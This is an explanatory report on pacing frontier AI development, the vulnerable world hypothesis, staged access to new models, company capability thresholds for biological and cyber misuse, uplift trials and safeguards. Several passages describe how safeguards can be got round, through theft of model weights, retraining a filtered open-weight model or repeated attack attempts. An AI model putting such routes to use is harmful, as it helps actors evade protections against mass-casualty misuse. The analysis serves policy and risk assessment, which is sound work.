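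Even if every company put off its next pretraining run by six weeks, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that each would lose only a few days, provided they kept researching. Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that to slow development, a policy has to reduce an input, such as computing power or labour, or make companies use it less efficiently. They propose limiting capability research to 15 percent of companies' chips and having auditors check how the chips are used. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research by AI makes progress extremely fast.

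Gan's square-root rule gives a similar estimate. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research. Cutting that to 15 percent would roughly halve the speed of research and add about nine months to Gan's 18-month scenario. But Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Dean published their proposal, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

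The effect of extra safety work on AI dates also depends on where its computing power comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers leaves their dates unchanged. A company could therefore announce a large increase in safety research without slowing down. That increase may still be worth making, since in Gan's baseline scenario, safety research that uses computing power taken from customers lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent.

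A cap on AI R&D compute slows research from the first day. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect the main benefit of a waiting period, which makes companies use older models, to come later. They would ideally combine the two.

How long American companies can hold back together depends partly on China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

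Amodei and Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, disagree about how much to slow AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow down but thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and so probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause American research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed. Their main disagreement is about how long safety research needs. American companies might gain much of that time by strictly limiting their own research if a year or two is enough, but they can't if it takes ten years.

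### Renting researchers by the hour

An actor that uses AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, has less need to compete for scarce specialists. It can rent thousands of agents today and stop paying when they finish.

Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If every agent ran the whole time, they did about a century of continuous work in less than four days, and no budget could have assembled 10,000 suitable mathematicians that quickly.

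The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours don't include the time people spent finding a promising approach, much as the eleven months for a Covid vaccine don't include the earlier research on messenger RNA. The agents would still have done a great deal of work in four days, but an actor without that approach might have needed much longer.

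Mathematics also suits agents unusually well. Software can check a proof without a laboratory, so thousands of agents can try different arguments and quickly discard the ones that fail. AI research is harder to speed up, because testing whether a new training method works at full size may require running it for weeks on expensive chips.

Economists disagree about how much that limits AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats computing power as a supply of automated researchers who can replace human ones, though it acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold them back. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, experiments limit progress, so extra researchers add nothing. In their appendix, researchers and experiments can partly substitute for each other, with researchers given about two thirds of the weight. Ten times as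 many researchers would then raise the combined research input about 4.7-fold, with no extra experiments. How much extra researchers help probably depends on how many are added. Automated researchers can design better experiments and cancel bad ones early, but if there are ten thousand of them, the last ones added may have nothing left to test.

Agents may also improve more slowly at choosing which results to trust. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates two kinds of research judgment. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, which a company can measure and so train. The second is knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model, which may take real-world trials to find out. If AI improved quickly at both, the model predicted AI that outperforms top experts by June 2027. If it improved only a sixth as fast at the second, the date moved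 to February 2029. These are one forum writer's assumptions, but they show how slow progress in one kind of work can cancel 20 months that cheap labour would otherwise save.

Buying labour in the form of AI agents doesn't remove the extra cost of haste either, because agents need chips. The supply of chips is limited in the short run, so one actor's extra agents partly displace another's. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Fortune reports that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. An actor in a hurry may now pay extra to data centre owners instead of to scarce specialists.

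How much time agents save therefore depends on the technology. Suppose one technology needs eight years of calculation and design followed by a year of tests. If agents reduce the eight years to a month, the total falls from nine years to about 13 months. Suppose another needs three years of calculation and design, two of experiments and four to build a factory. The same agents reduce its total from nine years to a little over six, and running ten times as many would save less than another month. The supply of chips and electricity increasingly limits how fast frontier AI can advance. A state with emergency powers may connect a power plant sooner, but new chip factories still take years to build.

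## When well-funded actors can have dangerous AI capabilities

Faster AI development also brings dangerous capabilities sooner. These are abilities of an AI model that could help someone cause large-scale harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Few actors both want to cause such harm and are able to. Governments and large companies have money, laboratories and specialists, but they have a lot to lose. The few people who would kill millions if they could usually lack the skill and equipment. The risk of deliberate harm therefore depends largely on how long each kind of actor has to wait for a capability.

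### Easy nukes and recipes for ruin

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that Szilard had also discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why. If the government closed physics departments, the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would get it right. Officials could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Even in the optimistic version of this scenario, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many cities.

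Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they greatly strengthen policing or global governance. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

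The danger comes partly from a group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Suppose this group is as small as one adult in ten million, or about 600 people worldwide. If one adult in a million has the means to cause a catastrophe, and having the means is unrelated to wanting to use them, the expected number of people with both is 0.0006. If a new tool gives the means to one adult in a thousand, the expected number rises to 0.6 without any change in motives.

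The more damage a weapon does with each use, the fewer people need to be able to make it before it threatens civilisation. A weapon that destroys one city would be such a threat only if many people could make it, while one that could kill a third of humanity would be a threat even if only a handful could.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, immensely destructive methods that governments could hardly control. He was surprised by how little of a nuclear weapon's cost comes from the energy it releases. Electricity with the energy of a thousand tons of TNT would cost about $50,000, and one large American bomb cost only about $8,000 per thousand tons of explosive power. Making the nuclear material is the expensive part of a first bomb, as it was in the Manhattan Project.

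This difficulty has kept nuclear weapons from almost everyone. Only nine states have them and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group ever has. The difficulty has also made attempts easier to detect, because the plants that produce the material are large and need unusual equipment. But this protection happens to come from the physics of nuclear weapons, and other dangerous technologies may not need such plants.

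We may be safe from some dangers only because no one knows how to cause them. Nielsen imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where the inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that burned across the planet. If similar methods exist on Earth, AI that speeds up science could reveal them long before it makes factories cheap.

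Nielsen argues that such a method could exist even though none has destroyed us yet, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, while people who understand a subject can search for the dangerous ones directly. He also describes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which people are extremely unlikely ever to discover anything so destructive. Nobody has shown which view is right, and Nielsen thinks scientists should not try to settle the question by finding a recipe. Even a warning can give people ideas. He suspects that early warnings about AI inspired several people who wanted power to start what are now the leading AI companies.

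### Who gets a new model first

A new AI model usually reaches its developer's own staff first, then approved partners, then paying customers. People who want a copy they can run without supervision usually have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Anthropic's Mythos models went through these stages in 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026), about 150 organisations received an early version, Mythos Preview, from April. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too disruptive for any existing safeguards, but it released a public model of the same class less than three months later.

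| Who | First access to a model of this class |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Before April 2026 |
| About 150 approved organisations | April 2026 |
| Paying customers, with safeguards | 9 June 2026 |
| Anyone who can download a model with similar general scores | By 4 November 2026 |

The last date is the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it would probably be later for cyber skills alone.

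The public model, Fable 5, was the same underlying model as Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. The latest pair works in much the same way. Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to all users and invited organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026).

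If the safeguards work, paying customers don't get Fable 5.2's most dangerous capabilities on its release date. When the safeguards flag a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.2, most Claude applications pass it to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 4.8 was already available in June, so customers whose cyber requests are flagged are using a model at least five months old. The release date is therefore too early an estimate of when ordinary customers get these capabilities, and too late an estimate for Anthropic's staff and approved partners.

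Companies also have models that outsiders cannot use yet. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the most dangerous level on its cyber scale. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. An analyst who studied only public models that week would have missed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, also has a section on unreleased models and refers to one model only as "Model 2".

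A state can try to steal a model instead of waiting for access to it. Anthropic estimated in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, that a sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing its weights. The company did not think that such states were currently making this a priority. For a state with good spies, the distance to a frontier model may therefore be short once it decides to try, and it depends more on the developer's security than on its release plans.

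### Thresholds for different actors

AI companies publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, above which a model needs stronger safeguards. Some of these thresholds specify the kind of actor the model would help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that cyber risk assessments consider attackers of different abilities, from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are skilled and often work for states.

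Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's 2025 definitions of High.

| Threshold | Actor | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential |
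| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replace the rare specialists the team would need to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Give them meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | None named | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on fairly well-defended targets |
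| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | None named | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

Anthropic has changed which actors its thresholds describe. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". It revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026, and by June the definition referred to a well-resourced team. The newer version covers more actors, since a company or a rich private group could also assemble such a team.

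Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had separate biological thresholds for helping amateurs and helping experts. *Frontier Safety Framework* v3.1 (2026) also classifies the people who might steal a model. The company now requires stronger security for models with a high risk of misuse, to protect them from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. States have even more resources, so a model that meets this standard may be safe from a criminal gang but not from an intelligence agency.

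The date at which a model crosses a threshold depends heavily on the actor in the definition. In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent as High for biology, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), which meant it was treating the model as able to help novices with known threats. Sixteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.2 could not replace the specialists a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon.

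This seems to suggest that novices become dangerous before experts do, but the thresholds also involve different weapons, and a fair comparison of actors has to keep the task the same. A state with good laboratories may be able to make a known weapon without any AI, so its date for CB-1 could be decades in the past.

Suppose a project needs 100 units of skill, and an AI model multiplies an actor's own skill by a factor that is 1 today and doubles every year.

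| Actor | Own skill | Multiplier needed | Years until it can succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained scientists | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Novice | 5 | 20 | 4.3 |

An evaluator who tests only novices would report that the danger begins in a little over four years. By then, the trained scientists would have had the capability for more than two years. If progress were twice as fast, each wait would halve, but the scientists would still have the capability before the novices.

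The order disappears if a model can do the entire job alone, because the actor's own skill no longer matters. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber describes nearly this situation, in which an attacker only has to state a goal. Cyber models have also been improving very quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High, and eight months later it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

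### Measured help to novices and experts

When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in 2026, it separately examined people with and without specialist knowledge. Experts on chemical weapons rated the model's help at or near the level of a specialist, while its help to chemists with doctorates but no such expertise was mostly moderate. Those chemists still did significantly better than a similar group who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that users with more expertise got more capability out of the model. This is some evidence that the model multiplies users' skill, as in the example above, instead of adding the same amount for everyone.

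Another exercise found almost the reverse. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert on AI models to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than every team with one. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, but the teams produced them in 16 hours.

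Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The September *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that the specialists did slightly better this time, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. With only five or six teams in each exercise, luck could explain either ranking. Together, the exercises suggest that the model can make up for much of what a general biologist lacks compared with a specialist, at least in planning.

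These generalists had doctorates, and each had an AI expert sitting beside them, so real novices would presumably have done worse. The September tests also included Anthropic's own science fellows. Anthropic rated their plans for a harmful agent only marginally feasible because the practical steps had large gaps. The fellows needed their own knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. Anthropic also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while other users carried the errors into their plans.

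A trial with the earlier Mythos Preview gives a clearer comparison of results with and without a model. *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card, reports that people planning a virology task without the model scored an average of 0.27 out of 1. The best average was 0.68, with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Plans made with its help had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for an older model, so most would still have failed.

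The experts also disagreed about how much the models helped them. Anthropic asked them to score Mythos 5.1 from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights few experts could provide). The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination* criticises Anthropic for relying on so few people and not asking outsiders to check its judgment that the model falls short of CB-2.

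Results for the newest model are similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that teams in one exercise did in 16 hours what would otherwise have taken 15 working days. A team of experts in the field wrote the best plan, but no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but doubts that such tests would show in advance when someone will work out how to overcome the models' remaining weaknesses.

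Each of these exercises ended with a written plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs from its Mythos 5 tests would work. The results are therefore better evidence about who can plan a project than about who can finish one.

### Do rich states need the help?

A state with nuclear weapons can already kill millions of people, so an AI model that helped it develop another weapon might add little to the danger. On this view, AI matters most for actors with strong motives and few resources, because it could provide the only thing a small violent group is missing. Other states can also deter a government by threatening to retaliate, but that threat doesn't work on someone who wants to die.

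This is a good reason to worry about novices, but it doesn't justify ignoring everyone else. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and a moderately rich one might want a cheaper substitute. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced teams develop new biological weapons, even though it can't replace most of their best specialists. Cyberattacks are different because states carry them out in peacetime, when a threat of nuclear retaliation would not be believable. A state that gets better at them will probably use its new ability, so extra help matters even if the state was already skilled.

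A lack of practical skill may still stop weaker groups, as it helped stop Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. In one of the Mythos 5 trials, teams without weapons expertise reported the least help with obtaining and producing materials, the steps where practical skill matters most. An AI model can explain a technique, but the user still has to carry it out and notice when something goes wrong.

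Cyberattacks face far fewer barriers of this kind, since an AI agent can do most of the work on a computer by itself. A small group may therefore become dangerous in cyberspace years before it does in biology, even if it uses the same model for both. Anthropic expects that better prompts and software could reduce some of the model's faults, such as inventing references and losing track of earlier instructions. The remaining barriers would then be mostly in the laboratory, and it is much harder to judge from written plans whether a novice could overcome those with an AI tutor.

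### Safeguards for the first actor and the rest

A government preparing for dangerous AI needs several forecasts, each with a named actor, a budget and a task. One could be the year when five science graduates with $1 million have an even chance of making a known biological weapon. Another could be the year when a state laboratory has the same chance of developing a new one. If officials average the two, they will probably protect the public from the laboratory too late and spend too much too early on defenses against the graduates.

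Safeguards must be ready by the time the first capable actor could misuse or steal the model, often before its release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly provides for this. It requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches High capability, and during development for one that reaches Critical, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For Astra, OpenAI restricted network access, improved the protection of the weights, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. Google DeepMind has added Tracked Capability Levels as an earlier warning below its Critical Capability Levels.

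Security is still weakest against the most capable attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic amended the security standard it used for its most capable models to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders and by insiders working for a state. Delaying development to improve security, as the company did when it delayed pretraining by six weeks, is most useful for models that a state would want to steal and couldn't soon build itself.

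Safeguards can make misuse more expensive and less likely to succeed for actors who come later, without making it impossible. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

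The reduction may still be more useful than it looks. If we treat these scores, very roughly, as the chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack, the chance of completing all ten in one attempt falls from 37 percent to 12 percent. Even at 12 percent, an attacker who can pay for 30 independent attempts has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A rich actor could also download the weights and train the model on the missing material. So Moonshot's precaution would hinder a poor or hurried attacker but hardly affect a state.

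An outright ban would also work better on some actors than on others. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg compares past attempts to ban technologies and finds that "None of the bans have been watertight." Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, or when many parties are involved. Human cloning has stayed rare mainly because almost nobody wants it. American controls on encryption exports in the 1990s largely failed because code was easy to copy.

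Training a frontier model meets his first condition, because it takes a huge data centre that is hard to hide. But demand is enormous, and several governments would have to agree. A finished open-weight model is more like encryption software. A ban on training a dangerous model might therefore hold for a while, but a ban on copying one would fail almost as soon as somebody published the weights.

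Delay is still useful if people use it to improve defences. Sandberg favours developing protective technologies before, or at least faster than, the dangerous ones they protect against. About two months before it released Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic did something similar by giving Mythos Preview to organisations that defend important software. That was enough time to fix some flaws, but many organisations take longer than two months to install a fix.

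In biology, governments can also control the physical supplies a plan depends on. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not own the machines. This would not stop a state that can build its own machines, but a small group with a downloaded model would still have to get its DNA from a company that checks its orders.
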